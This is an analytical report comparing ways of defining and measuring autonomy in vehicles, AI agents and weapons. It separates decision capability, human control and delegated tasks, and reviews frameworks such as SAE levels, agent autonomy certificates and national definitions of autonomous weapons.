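Popular summaries often reintroduce capability into the levels. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020) reproduces one based on the 2014 edition, in which Level 5 means performance "equal to that of a human driver, in every driving scenario". This definition combines a standard of skill with a range of conditions. The same summary describes Level 2 by the driver's hands being off the wheel and foot off the pedal, but omits the duty to supervise, which is the most important thing for a Level 2 driver to know. Shneiderman also notes a similar problem with the name of Tesla's Autopilot. Tesla stated that the system required active supervision and did not make the car autonomous, but critics thought the name suggested greater capability and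 might encourage drivers to relax.

The standard also leaves out some machines that take control. Jamieson and Skraaning point out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that the 2016 edition excludes automated emergency braking and lane keeping assistance, although it counts control of speed and lane position as parts of driving. SAE's levels cover features that drive for a sustained period, so a car that brakes by itself at the last moment may be at Level 0. Neither that label nor a loop grade shows that the car can act against what its driver is doing, like the fighter aircraft that pulls up before it hits the ground.

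### Scales with several axes

Some engineers responded to the limits of single scales by adding axes. In the 2000s the US National Institute of Standards and Technology led a working group on *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems* (ALFUS). Evaluators who use ALFUS rate an unmanned vehicle on human independence, mission complexity and environmental complexity. A vehicle that crosses an empty car park without help might score high on independence and low on both kinds of complexity.

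Mission complexity and environmental complexity together resemble the task set, with mission complexity covering the functions and environmental complexity the conditions. Human independence resembles the control relationship, but it is partly an ability, as independence is in Sartor and Omicini's scheme.

ALFUS has no separate axis for capability, but evaluators can infer it from all three ratings together. A vehicle that completes a difficult mission over rough ground with little help must be fairly capable. Evaluators cannot infer low capability from low ratings, however, because a very capable vehicle that has only patrolled a runway will score low on complexity until someone tests it on something harder.

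ALFUS also lets evaluators combine the ratings into a summary level, which brings back the problem of choosing weights. Suppose a simple vehicle scores 9 for independence, 2 for mission complexity and 2 for environmental complexity, while a more sophisticated one scores 3, 7 and 6. With equal weights, the simple vehicle averages about 4.3 and the sophisticated one about 5.3. If independence counts double, the order reverses, with the simple vehicle at 5.5 and the sophisticated one at about 4.8. The separate ratings don't depend on the weights, so an evaluator who publishes them lets readers apply their own.

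The Swiss legal scholars Monika Simmler and Ruth Frischknecht separate automation from technical autonomy in *A taxonomy of human–machine collaboration* (2021) and give each five levels. Automation concerns how far the machine takes over from the human, as in the older scales. Technical autonomy concerns characteristics of the machine itself, including how transparent and predictable it is and whether it adapts. In this taxonomy, the toaster is highly automated but has almost no technical autonomy. A learning program that only advises a judge could have a great deal of technical autonomy and a low level of automation.

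That separation corrects the main omission in the ten levels, but technical autonomy is not quite the same as decision capability. A system can be opaque, adaptive and hard to predict and still make bad decisions. A good chess program with fixed code may be easier to predict than a bad one that is still learning. Simmler and Frischknecht focused on governance and accountability, where it matters a great deal whether a person could have foreseen what the machine would do. An engineer deciding whether the machine was ready for the job would need another measure. The scheme also has no axis for the task, so advice about a prison sentence and advice about a film can occupy the same position on it.

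### The case against levels

The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) recommended that the Pentagon abandon levels of autonomy. The advisory task force that wrote it had reviewed many Pentagon-funded studies of such levels and concluded that the levels did more harm than good in design. Its main objection was that levels direct attention to the computer, when the result depends on how the computer and its operator work together. It also objected that levels suggest that machine intelligence comes in discrete grades and that a class of vehicle can operate at one level for a whole mission.

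A drone can be at several levels of automation at once. It can return to base automatically when it loses its radio link and follow a route from point to point, while a person makes every decision about its camera. Its operator may also want to land it by hand in a crosswind and automatically on a calm day. Averaging the levels would give a figure that doesn't describe any of these arrangements.

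The Defense Science Board proposed replacing the levels with a framework of three views. One sets out which cognitive functions belong to the vehicle operator, the team leader and the mission commander, and divides each function between human and computer. Another shows how that division changes during the mission. The third lists trade-offs that automation can shift across the whole system. For example, a planner that produces very precise results in familiar situations may become brittle in unfamiliar ones, and a planner that uses less computation may get stuck with a bad plan. Three years later, *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (Bornstein, 2015) presented the framework to the defence industry, so it had at least reached the people who set the Department of Defense's research priorities.

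This framework doesn't rank machines, which helps designers but is a disadvantage for officials who have to write rules. The task force still described autonomy as a single continuum, from complete human control of all decisions to the delegation of many functions under high-level supervision. That removes the boundaries between levels but keeps the assumption that control decreases as delegation increases. The task force's claim that levels had led to designs with specific functions and poor overall resilience is a judgement about past programmes, and it is harder to verify than the logical point that one vehicle can be at several levels at once.

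Erik Theunissen and Brandon Suarez reached a similar position from the operator's side. In their chapter of *Autonomous Systems*, a NATO volume edited by Williams and Scharre, they argue that high levels of autonomy are not necessarily desirable for many tasks, and that the best solutions combine autonomous and human control.

*Tomorrow's Human–Machine Design Tools* (Johnson, Bradshaw and Feltovich, 2018) takes the objection further by proposing that designers replace levels with an analysis of interdependence, meaning how people and machines rely on each other during a task. A level shows who does a piece of work but gives little information about what the other party needs to see, say or do for that work to succeed.

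The method they developed with colleagues, called coactive design, starts by breaking a job into small tasks and listing the abilities each requires. The designer then records whether each team member can do the task alone, can do it unreliably, can contribute to it, or cannot do it at all. For each member who might perform the task, the designer also records whether another member could help. This analysis produces three kinds of requirements. *Observability* means that each party can see the relevant parts of the other's state and knowledge. *Predictability* means that each can anticipate the other's actions well enough to plan around them. *Directability* means that each can influence what the other does.

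The delivery robot can usually open doors but sometimes cannot find the handle. A designer who thinks in levels of automation might ask whether the robot should open doors by itself or ask for approval, but neither helps when it cannot find the handle. A designer using coactive analysis would note that the robot is unreliable at finding handles and that a person is good at it. They would then show a person the camera image, let the person mark the handle, and leave the arm movement to the robot. This gives the human more influence without making the robot do less of the work.

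Johnson and his colleagues used the method in the Virtual Robotics Challenge, a 2013 contest that the US defence research agency DARPA ran with simulated disaster robots. Their team came first out of 26. The result shows that the method can support excellent work under pressure. It is weaker evidence that the method caused the win, since the teams also differed in programming skill and experience.

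### High automation with high control

Shneiderman argues that Sheridan and Verplank's list led designers to believe that any gain in computer automation meant a loss of human control, and vice versa. He replaces the single scale with two axes, one for each, and urges designers to aim for high values on both.

His examples fill all four quadrants. Clocks, mousetraps and landmines have little automation and little human control. Piano playing has little automation but a lot of human control, which is why people enjoy it. Airbags and pacemakers are highly automated and allow little human control, because there is no time for anyone to intervene. A phone camera has a lot of both. It sets the focus and aperture and compensates for shaking hands. Its user frames the picture, chooses the moment and can touch the screen to move the focus from a bush to the person behind it.

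He also describes four ways to give pain medication to a hospital patient.

| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| **High human control** | The patient squeezes a trigger for medication, within safety limits | The patient squeezes a trigger, and software uses sensors and patient data to choose a suitable dose |
| **Low human control** | A drip delivers a fixed amount at regular times | Software chooses doses from the time of day, activity and body sensors |

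All the designs do the same job, but the patient's control differs between the two that Shneiderman rates as high. In the simpler one, the patient uses the trigger to control how often they get medication and how much they get in total, up to a limit and with a lockout of typically 6 to 10 minutes between doses. In the more automated one, the patient asks for medication and the software decides the dose. On the ten-level scale, the dose decision has moved from the human to the machine.

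Shneiderman still counts the human as highly in control, for reasons that involve other functions and other people. The patient starts each dose and can find out why the limits exist. Staff in a control centre watch hundreds of pumps, respond to failures and review the records. Overall, the design may well give people more effective control than a simple trigger, but it removes some control in one place and adds it in others.

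The disagreement between the one-dimensional scale and the two axes therefore depends partly on whether someone is describing a single decision or a whole product. For a single decision, either the patient or the software chooses the dose, and more control for one means less for the other. A product involves many decisions, and automating some of them can give a person more control over others. A surgical robot, for example, handles the precision while the surgeon decides where to cut, so the surgeon can make a finer incision than an unaided hand could.

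High automation and high control can also coexist within a single function if the machine acts by default and the human can override it. The camera's automatic focus works this way. Overriding a machine takes time and attention, and Shneiderman accepts that airbags, anti-lock brakes and defensive weapons leave too little time. He blames excessive automation for the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in which a flight-control system relied on a single sensor and pilots had not been trained to override it. He also thinks people sometimes have too much control, and approves of devices that prevent a drunk driver from starting a car.

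The phone camera proves that high automation and high human control can coexist, but his argument does not establish how often designers can achieve both in harder cases. He places the tasks that most need this combination, which are complex and poorly understood, at the frontier of research. His example of a car that has both is a goal for 2040. He also leaves objective measures of control and autonomy to future researchers, so the positions of products on his diagram are informed judgements.

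Shneiderman and the supporters of coactive design agree that levels lead designers to think about machines in isolation, but they disagree about what should replace the levels. Johnson and his colleagues want robots to behave more like interdependent teammates. Shneiderman says that computers are not teammates or partners, and that a designer should treat the computer as a powerful device that a responsible person operates.

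### Should designers keep using levels?

Sheridan said in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with technical systems, debated the value of the levels in a special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*. EE World's *researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* describes the issue as an effort to help research catch up with the makers of automated cars, trucks and drones. The issue opened with a paper by David Kaber of North Carolina State University, who criticised much of the research on levels but wanted to keep the approach.

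According to Jamieson and Skraaning, Kaber defends levels of automation on practical grounds. He admits that experiments on levels have produced conflicting results, but he considers levels handy and the best thing human factors researchers can currently offer designers, who he thinks should be reluctant to discard them without a replacement. He wants more detailed models that would predict human performance better. He also cites SAE's adoption of driving levels as evidence that people find such schemes useful.

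Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who have studied operators in realistic simulators of complex industrial plants, answer that a model that predicts poorly isn't useful to anyone designing a safety-critical system. They argue that most of the experimental support comes from students performing simple laboratory tasks. They also doubt that more detail will help. In 1985, a researcher named Price warned that methods for dividing work between people and machines needed large amounts of performance data that did not exist and probably never would. Jamieson and Skraaning think he was right, and that complex plants behave in ways that no table of levels can predict.

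They also cite evidence from people who tried to use levels at work. A working group for the US Federal Aviation Administration found that several airlines had begun with strict definitions of automation levels for their pilots, but concluded with experience that the definitions assumed a simple hierarchy that didn't exist. A pilot can select the autopilot, automatic throttle and flight management system separately or in different combinations. The airlines rewrote their policies so that pilots could use whatever combination suited the situation. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone had found levels useful, and nobody said yes. That response could have many explanations. The airlines' experience is better evidence because they had put the levels into practice and then changed their procedures.

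In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (2017), Christopher Wickens defends the approach he helped create, arguing that designers can simplify or elaborate it to deal with some of Kaber's concerns. His defence centres on the degree of automation, a combined measure that rises when automation reaches a higher level or a later stage. A system that interprets sonar readings and also chooses a route has a higher degree of automation than one that only interprets them. The measure is meant to predict a trade-off in which more automation helps while everything works but can leave people worse prepared for a failure. Mica Endsley also defends levels in the special issue, in *Level of Automation Forms a Key Aspect of Autonomy Design*. A designer who adopts a different framework still has to decide how much of each function to automate.

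Jamieson and Skraaning anticipated that researchers could define separate hierarchies for each stage and function, and let the levels change with circumstances. That would describe an aircraft or a power plant more accurately, but each description would fit only one system, and designers would lose the general predictions that were supposed to make levels useful. Wickens's combined measure instead keeps a general prediction by putting different arrangements on one scale, including some that are hard to rank. For example, one sonar system might do all the analysis but make no choices, while another does little analysis but chooses the route. Ranking these two by degree of automation requires deciding how much extra weight to give a later stage.

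How serious this is depends on the design problem. An engineer might be deciding whether a computer should wait for approval before closing a valve or close it unless someone objects. Levels 5 and 6 clearly describe the two options for this one function, and an experiment can test both with the plant's own operators. For an entire control room, with hundreds of valves, alarms and automatic procedures, the engineer would need to rate each important function separately.

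## How do scales for AI agents treat capability, control and tasks?

An AI agent is a program that uses one or more AI models to carry out a request by taking actions, such as browsing the web, running code or editing files. Since 2023, researchers and companies have proposed new autonomy scales for agents. Some borrow from SAE's driving levels and mix dimensions in the same way. Others try to separate what an agent can do from the control people have over it, and their definitions do this better than their measurements.

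### Capability as the key to higher levels

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) proposed separate scales for capability and autonomy in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. On the capability scale, a Competent system performs at least as well as the median skilled adult, an Expert system reaches the 90th percentile, an Exceptional one the 99th, and a Superhuman one outperforms everyone. In September 2023 they rated ChatGPT below all of these, as "Emerging AGI", because it wrote short essays competently but was much weaker at mathematics and getting facts right.

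The autonomy scale runs from Level 0, where people use no AI, to Level 5, where AI acts as an agent. At the levels in between, AI serves in turn as a tool, consultant, collaborator and expert. A table links this scale to the capability scale by listing the capability that would "unlock" each level of autonomy. An AI consultant, which might summarise documents on request, would probably succeed with Expert narrow AI or Emerging AGI. A fully autonomous personal assistant would probably need Exceptional AGI or superintelligence, and the table marked it "not yet unlocked".

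People need not use every level of autonomy that a system's capability unlocks. Even when fully self-driving cars are widely available, people will have reason to drive without automation if they are learning, taking a driving test or simply enjoy driving. Capability therefore sets a maximum level of autonomy but no minimum. Morris and colleagues also describe the capability and autonomy scales as correlated, though their table contains predictions rather than data. The maximum would produce a correlation even if designers chose at random among the levels available to them, because only capable systems could reach the highest ones.

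The definitions in the two scales overlap. "Expert" describes a skill as much as a role. Level 5 also assumes that the AI follows human intentions without continuous oversight and consults people when appropriate, so an incompetent program that nobody supervises has no obvious place on the scale. A later Google framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), expands the treatment of capability with a taxonomy of the aspects of human cognition that an AGI should match.

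### An autonomy scale that counts tasks

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) describes agents on four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. It defines autonomy as the capacity to act without external direction or control, and adapts SAE's levels to grade it. At A.1, an agent can carry out a single automated task while its principal, the person or system it works for, directly oversees everything else. At A.2, it can carry out a range of tasks, with the principal ready to take over. At A.3, it performs most tasks but relies on the principal for critical decisions. At A.4, it performs all tasks in certain circumstances, and at A.5, it performs all tasks without oversight.

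Most of these steps add tasks and reduce supervision together, so an agent that does one small job unsupervised has no clear place on the scale. A spam filter, for example, may run for years without anyone approving its decisions. It would be at A.1 if rated by its number of tasks, but near A.5 if rated by its lack of supervision. The rating also depends on which tasks are counted, since the filter performs every task involved in filtering. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel seem to count tasks within a job, because they rate a Waymo driverless car at A.4 although it only drives, and record its narrowness under generality.

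Efficacy is an agent's ability to affect its surroundings. It combines the size of the agent's effects with the kind of environment, which may be simulated, mediated by people, or physical. An agent with limited powers in the physical world gets the same score, E.3, as one with comprehensive control of a simulation. Efficacy partly captures the difference between a toaster and a mine that mechanism and supervision leave out. But it depends on both the agent's abilities and where people put the agent, so it mixes capability with task set. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel present the scores as rough guidance and accept that the weights may need to change for particular uses.

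Goal complexity and generality are closer to pure capability. Goal complexity measures how well an agent can break a goal into parts and balance them, and generality measures how many kinds of task it can master. Together, the four ratings form a profile.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
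| ChatGPT-3.5, as a chatbot | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo driverless car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate four systems as illustrations. They give AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the same rating for autonomy but different ratings on everything else. They rate ChatGPT-3.5 as more general than AlphaGo but less autonomous.

The profiles also change when developers modify an agent. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel expect that better reasoning may raise both autonomy and goal complexity, because the agent can get past more obstacles without guidance. Because they define autonomy as a capacity, an upgrade that lets an agent do more by itself raises its autonomy on this scale even if its owner supervises it as before.

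### One agent, five roles for its user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) avoids that result by defining autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. The paper treats autonomy as a decision that developers can make separately from the agent's capability and environment.

To illustrate this, Feng and colleagues imagine one agent and vary only the user's role. The agent has a model that can operate a computer through its screen, and tools for browsing, running code and writing documents. It shares an ordinary computer with its user, who asks for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since ChatGPT came out. The last column of the table lists systems that Feng and colleagues placed at each level, based on public releases and demonstrations as of June 2025.

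| Level | User's role | What the user does in the example | Example systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and carries out the research, while the agent suggests searches, summarises reports and completes code | Microsoft Copilot |
| 2 | Collaborator | Edits the agent's plan, keeps some of the work and can take over the agent's share at any time | OpenAI Operator |
| 3 | Consultant | Comments on the plan and sources, and can pause the agent or request changes | Gemini Deep Research |
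| 4 | Approver | Supplies passwords and approves specified kinds of action | Devin, Manus |
| 5 | Observer | Can read the activity log and use an emergency off switch | Voyager, The AI Scientist |

The example is similar to the matched pairs of missiles and thermostats, but it has five versions, and they match more closely because a developer can change the user's role without replacing the model or the tools. It is a thought experiment, but nothing in it looks impossible to build. It is easy to imagine a capable agent that has to consult its user before each action.

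The request stays the same at each level, but the set of tasks left to the agent grows. At Level 1 the user decides what to read and which data to analyse, and at Level 5 the agent decides both. A Level 3 agent may ask the user what the report should be like, a Level 4 agent proposes a format for the user to confirm, and a Level 5 agent just writes the report. As with target selection in the Harpy, a single change can both give the system a decision and remove the human from it.

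The five roles also don't correspond exactly to the loop grades. At Level 4, the user may be in the loop for login screens but have no say over which dataset the agent downloads. At Level 5, the user cannot steer the agent but can watch it and shut it down. Under Scharre and Horowitz's definition, that user would be on the loop, although Feng and colleagues call the agent fully autonomous.

The user may also be another AI, because Feng and colleagues define a user as whoever issues the initial request, human or AI. A chatbot that asks a specialised medical agent for information becomes that agent's user. The medical agent could consult the chatbot at every step and so count as a low-autonomy agent, even if no human sees the exchange. The levels therefore measure human control only when the user is human.

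Feng and colleagues separate autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form and carry out intentions. Agency depends partly on the agent's tools. An agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day in the background without supervision has low agency and high autonomy. An agent with many tools that keeps asking its user for feedback has higher agency and lower autonomy. Agency in this sense overlaps with the set of tasks an agent can be given, since removing a tool rules out the tasks that need it.

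*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) adapts the five roles and adds five separate levels of agency, which measure an agent's operational reach. It also separates reversibility from approval. Whether someone can undo an action, such as deleting a file, depends on the action and what it takes to roll it back, not on whether a manager approved it.

Morris and colleagues predicted that full autonomy would probably require Exceptional AGI. Feng and colleagues later gave their highest autonomy level to Voyager, which plays the video game Minecraft, and The AI Scientist, which automates research, though neither has exceptional ability across most human tasks. This is only a partial counterexample, because Morris and colleagues had in mind agents that people successfully adopt, and playing Minecraft requires less trust than managing someone's affairs. Feng and colleagues note that a less capable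 agent can act autonomously if its tasks are simple and well defined.

### How measurement brings capability back

If developers decide how autonomous an agent is, other people need a way to find out what they decided. Feng and colleagues propose *autonomy certificates*, digital documents that state the maximum level at which an agent may operate. The developer would give an outside body, such as a government agency or a non-profit, a working copy of the agent and an argument that it behaves at a particular level and no higher. That body would run its own tests before issuing the certificate.

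Each certificate would apply to an agent with a particular model, prompts, tools and environment. A developer who changed any of these would have to renew the certificate, because the change might alter how the agent interacts with its user. For example, a new tool that can modify a database creates more situations in which the agent may need approval. Developers can choose the level separately from the agent's capability, but they cannot assume that it will stay the same after an upgrade.

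Feng and colleagues sketch a test procedure called an *assisted evaluation*. Evaluators choose a pass mark, T, for accuracy or task completion, then run the agent on benchmark tasks without help. If it reaches T on all the main tasks, they classify it as Level 5. If it doesn't, a user gives Level 4 help by approving and rejecting actions. If the agent still falls short, the user adds the advice typical of Level 3, and so on until the agent passes. Evaluators then assign the level from a record of the user's involvement. To save money, they can start at the level they expect and work up or down.

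This procedure finds the least help an agent needs to succeed, which depends on how capable the agent is. Suppose T is 80% and two agents have the same design. Both invite comments on their plans and continue if nobody replies. One has a strong model and scores 85% alone. The other has a weaker model and scores 50% alone, 65% with approvals and 82% with advice. The strong agent is rated Level 5 and the weak one Level 3, although their developers made the same decision about the user's role. If the evaluators lower T to 60%, the weak agent rises to Level 4 without any change to its code.

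Design still affects the result, because an agent that cannot continue without approval will fail the first round, however good its model is. For agents that can use help, the measured level is therefore roughly the lower of two levels: the highest at which the design lets the agent finish, and the highest at which the agent is capable of passing.

An unreliable agent that never asks for help is harder to assign a level. It operates at Level 5 by design but fails the first round, and in later rounds evaluators offer help that it may be unable to use. They might give it a low level or none at all, yet in deployment it would keep making mistakes on its own. A certificate meant to cap autonomy should not miss such an agent.

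Feng and colleagues first propose to measure the involvement an agent *requests*, which fits their definition, but their procedure measures the involvement it *needs*. The two differ when a cautious agent requests more than it needs or an overconfident one requests less. Evaluators could stay closer to the definition by keeping a user available throughout and recording when the agent stops to ask, whether or not the answer improves its score. They would still need to test separately whether the agent can proceed when the user refuses.

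Some researchers define autonomy as capability, which Feng and colleagues wanted to exclude. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) defines an agent's autonomy as the complexity of the tasks it can reliably handle without human assistance. By that definition, an agent that has to ask permission for everything is still highly autonomous if it could reliably complete complex tasks alone. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of ways to evaluate agents, found that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks.

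### What a system can do and what its owner allows

Companies that deploy agents have a practical reason to separate capability from permission. In *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), Zheng, Dong and colleagues at the oil company ExxonMobil describe a framework for reviewing the company's AI systems. Reviewers give each system a capability level from C1 to C5 and an allowed autonomy level from A1 to A5. They compare this to employment, where someone may be able to do a task and still need approval.

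| Number | Capability level (C) | Allowed autonomy level (A) | Scope at the allowed level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recognises patterns and returns results when called | Performs a task when a person invokes it | One local task |
| 2 | Reasons well enough to advise people | Gives advice, and people act on it | Support for decisions |
| 3 | Plans, uses tools and completes tasks that people define | Acts under supervision, with approval or a way to undo or limit harm | A workflow |
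| 4 | Plans and completes open-ended work from a goal | Pursues a goal within set limits, with no approval of single steps | A system |
| 5 | Runs and adapts a whole operation | Acts within policies without human intervention | The organisation |

Reviewers first assess capability, which limits the allowed levels they can consider. They then choose a level by weighing the possible harm, whether people could reverse it, and who would be accountable. If the risk is unacceptable even at A1, developers must redesign the system before deployment.

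One of the two systems that Zheng and colleagues describe looks for gaps in the company's data, including live readings from drilling sensors. On request, a supervising agent has one specialised agent find the gaps, another diagnose the cause from job logs, and a third start a repair. Each specialised agent would rate only C3 by itself, but together they can work towards a general goal, so reviewers rated the whole system C4. Developers can therefore raise a system's capability by connecting existing agents, without improving any of them.

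The company runs this system at A3, one level below its limit. A person monitors it and approves consequential actions, because a repair job that reloads missing data could corrupt other data that depends on it or waste a lot of computing power. Zheng and colleagues considered A3 acceptable because people can check the results against reliable records and reverse the repairs. This reasoning holds only if the supervisor notices corrupted data in time to undo it, which requires effective control as well as the formal power to approve actions.

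The other system helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year from oil and gas operations. It searches databases, interprets drawings and calculates equipment sizes. Reviewers rated it C3 because it sends each question to a suitable specialist agent but does not break an open-ended goal into a plan. It runs at A2, so it only gives advice. Nobody can check its answers against an independent record, interpreting them takes engineering judgement, and people cannot undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down a well.

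The two systems show a real organisation setting permission below capability and giving specific reasons. Zheng and colleagues also think the cases demonstrate that the framework manages risk effectively, which is a much bigger claim. They describe how the company made its decisions, but give no error or incident rates for comparing the chosen levels with the alternatives.

### A ceiling and a missing column

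In this framework, a system's permitted autonomy level cannot be higher than its capability level, so a C1 system can run only at A1, while a C5 system can run at any level. This allows 15 of the 25 combinations that would be possible if the two five-level scales were independent.

This ceiling is partly practical, because a multi-step workflow is not performable, in Bradshaw and colleagues' sense, for a system that cannot plan. It is also partly a safety rule that keeps organisations from giving authority to systems that would misuse it through incompetence.

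But Zheng and colleagues also write that a less capable system may receive greater freedom within a tightly constrained scope. Their table makes this hard to do because it ties a system's freedom to its capability, however small its job. It limits a C1 system to A1, where the system may act only when a person invokes it. A simple thermostat has no more than C1 capability, yet it switches the heating on and off without being invoked, and it is harmless because its job is so small.

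The sentence can be read in a way that fits the table. A C3 system might run at A3 while a C4 system with a riskier job runs at A2. Both stay within their limits, and the less capable system has more freedom. The word "scope" is still a problem, because the scope of the work rises with the allowed level, from a single task at A1 to an entire organisation at A5. A company that wanted to give a simple program complete freedom over one tiny task would need the supervision of A5 and the scope of A1, and no level combines them.

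The same bundling affects comparisons between levels. Zheng and colleagues note that the company could run the data system at A2 instead of A3 without reassessing its capability. This would change both human control and the system's tasks, because at A2 the system only recommends repairs and people carry them out. Recording scope in a separate column would remove the conflict, and reviewers could then decide how much supervision a job needs at each level of capability.

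### Reading autonomy from code

*Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) looks for evidence of design decisions in the software that surrounds a model. It rates applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for making agents work together, from their code, without running them. This is cheaper than a live test, and the agent cannot do any damage.

"Measuring AI Agent Autonomy" rates each application as lower, middle or higher in autonomy on five attributes. Two concern impact: the actions available to the agents and the environment in which they run. The other three concern oversight: whether interactions between agents follow a fixed course or can continue without limit, how often the agents consult a human, and whether anyone can see what the agents are doing. Some ratings depend on a single setting. For example, AutoGen, a framework for building agents,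 has a setting for human input with options to ask after every step, to continue until a person ends the process, or never to ask.

Three researchers rated ten applications. Eight let agents run arbitrary code, seven never consulted the user, and six did both. If the two features were unrelated, one would expect about 5.6 applications to have both (0.8 × 0.7 × 10), so the ratings are no evidence that developers who allow more powerful actions keep closer control. Ten applications are far too few to rule it out. An application can have either feature without the other. AutoTx gave its agents only prepared tools but never consulted the user, while GPT-Academic allowed arbitrary code and always consulted the user.

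The raters also agreed less on some attributes than on others. Fleiss' kappa, which measures this agreement, is 0 when raters agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree completely. It was 0.64 overall and 0.65 for human involvement, but only 0.30 for actions, partly because developers can add their own tools that are hard to find in the code.

Code inspection does not measure the model's capability, so the ratings would stay the same if a developer replaced a weak model with a much stronger one. Code inspection therefore separates design from capability better than assisted evaluation does, but its ratings are a poor guide to what the agent will achieve.

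It also captures formal control better than effective control. One agent in a system may consult a person while others work unseen, and a log that helps a programmer find a bug may be useless to the person relying on the agent. Cihon and colleagues raise a related problem with counting approvals, asking whether an agent that seeks approval only after trying several search tools is more or less autonomous than one that seeks it after every mouse click. They suggest that it may depend on which actions need approval, in which case measuring control also requires considering the task.

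The table below compares these scales and a four-level scale from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation. As Lassiter and Bent summarise the OECD scale, at the lowest level the system only recommends actions, and the other three levels correspond to a human in, on and out of the loop. In the table, "Merges" means that a change in the dimension can alter the level even though the scale is mainly about something else.

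| Scale | Decision capability | Control relationship | Task set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues, autonomy levels | Rated separately, but merged into the definition of Level 5 | Varies | Merges: the AI's share of the work grows |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, autonomy levels | Merges: the levels describe what an agent is able to do | Varies | Merges: the number of tasks grows |
| Feng and colleagues, user roles | Holds fixed | Varies, though the user may be an AI | Holds the request and tools fixed, but the agent's share of the work grows |
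| Feng and colleagues, assisted evaluation | Merges: better agents need less help | Varies the help available | Holds the benchmark tasks fixed |
| *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* | Varies | Holds fixed, with no human assistance | Varies in complexity, as the yardstick for capability |
| Zheng and colleagues, capability levels | Varies | Leaves out | Leaves out what people have delegated |
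| Zheng and colleagues, allowed levels | Sets the highest level available | Varies | Merges: scope grows with the level |
| Cihon and colleagues, code ratings | Leaves out | Varies, in three oversight ratings | Varies separately, through actions and environment |
| OECD levels | Leaves out | Varies | Merges at one step, when the system begins to act as well as advise |

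## Which dimension do weapons policies and AI laws regulate?

When a government defines autonomy in law or military policy, it decides which machines the rules cover. That definition is much harder to change than a company's autonomy scale for its AI agents, since the company can replace a poor scale the following year. Diplomats have argued for more than a decade about how to define autonomous weapons. Boulanin and Verbruggen sorted the main proposals into three groups, which match the dimensions of decision capability, human control and delegated tasks.

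The United States and the campaigning organisation Human Rights Watch define autonomous weapons by how much control humans have over them. In the US definition, an autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. Human Rights Watch's 2012 report *Losing Humanity* classified weapons by whether a human is in, on or out of the loop. It treated a weapon as fully autonomous if the human was out of the loop, or was on the loop but with supervision so limited that they were effectively out of it.

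The United Kingdom's 2017 definition was based on capability and used almost the same wording as Andrew Williams's account of autonomous systems. To count as autonomous, a weapon had to understand higher-level intent and choose among several courses of action, though humans might still oversee it.

The International Committee of the Red Cross and Switzerland base their definitions of autonomous weapons on the delegated task. The Red Cross defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and attacks targets without human intervention. Switzerland's 2016 working definition covers weapons that carry out tasks governed by international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict) "in partial or full replacement of a human".

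Boulanin and Verbruggen admit that this grouping is "hardly ideal". The American and Red Cross definitions are almost equivalent despite being in different groups, because handing target selection to a machine such as the Harpy also removes the human from that decision. The British definition differs from both much more clearly.

### One drone under five definitions

Suppose a drone circles over a 20-kilometre square for an hour and dives into any radar whose signal matches a stored list. One version has no radio link after launch. A second lets an operator watch and abort an attack, and a third waits for the operator to approve each attack. A separate, much more capable aircraft plans its own mission from a general order but waits for approval before each shot.

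| Definition | Drone with no link | Drone with an abort button | Drone that needs approval | Capable aircraft that needs approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Autonomous | Autonomous | Semi-autonomous | Semi-autonomous |
| Human Rights Watch, 2012 | Out of the loop | On the loop, if supervision is real | In the loop | In the loop |
| United Kingdom, 2017 | Not autonomous | Not autonomous | Not autonomous | Probably autonomous |
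| Red Cross | Autonomous | Autonomous | Not autonomous | Not autonomous |
| Switzerland, 2016 | Autonomous | Autonomous | Arguably autonomous | Arguably autonomous |

No version of the drone is autonomous under the British definition, because matching a signal to a list doesn't require understanding anyone's intent. The aircraft probably is autonomous under that definition, even though a human approves every shot. The Swiss definition is the broadest. It covers software that finds and identifies a radar, because that software partly replaces a human even if a person makes the final decision.

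A government that used the 2017 British definition could therefore promise never to build autonomous weapons and still buy the drone with no link. A House of Lords committee complained in 2018 that the definition differed from those of most other governments.

Private contracts can also leave unclear which dimension of autonomy they restrict. According to WTOP News' *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026), the AI company Anthropic wanted a contractual assurance that the US military would not use its technology in fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth insisted that the company allow any use the Pentagon considered lawful. How much such an assurance would rule out depends on whether "fully autonomous" refers to a weapon's intelligence or to the absence of a human.

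### The American directive

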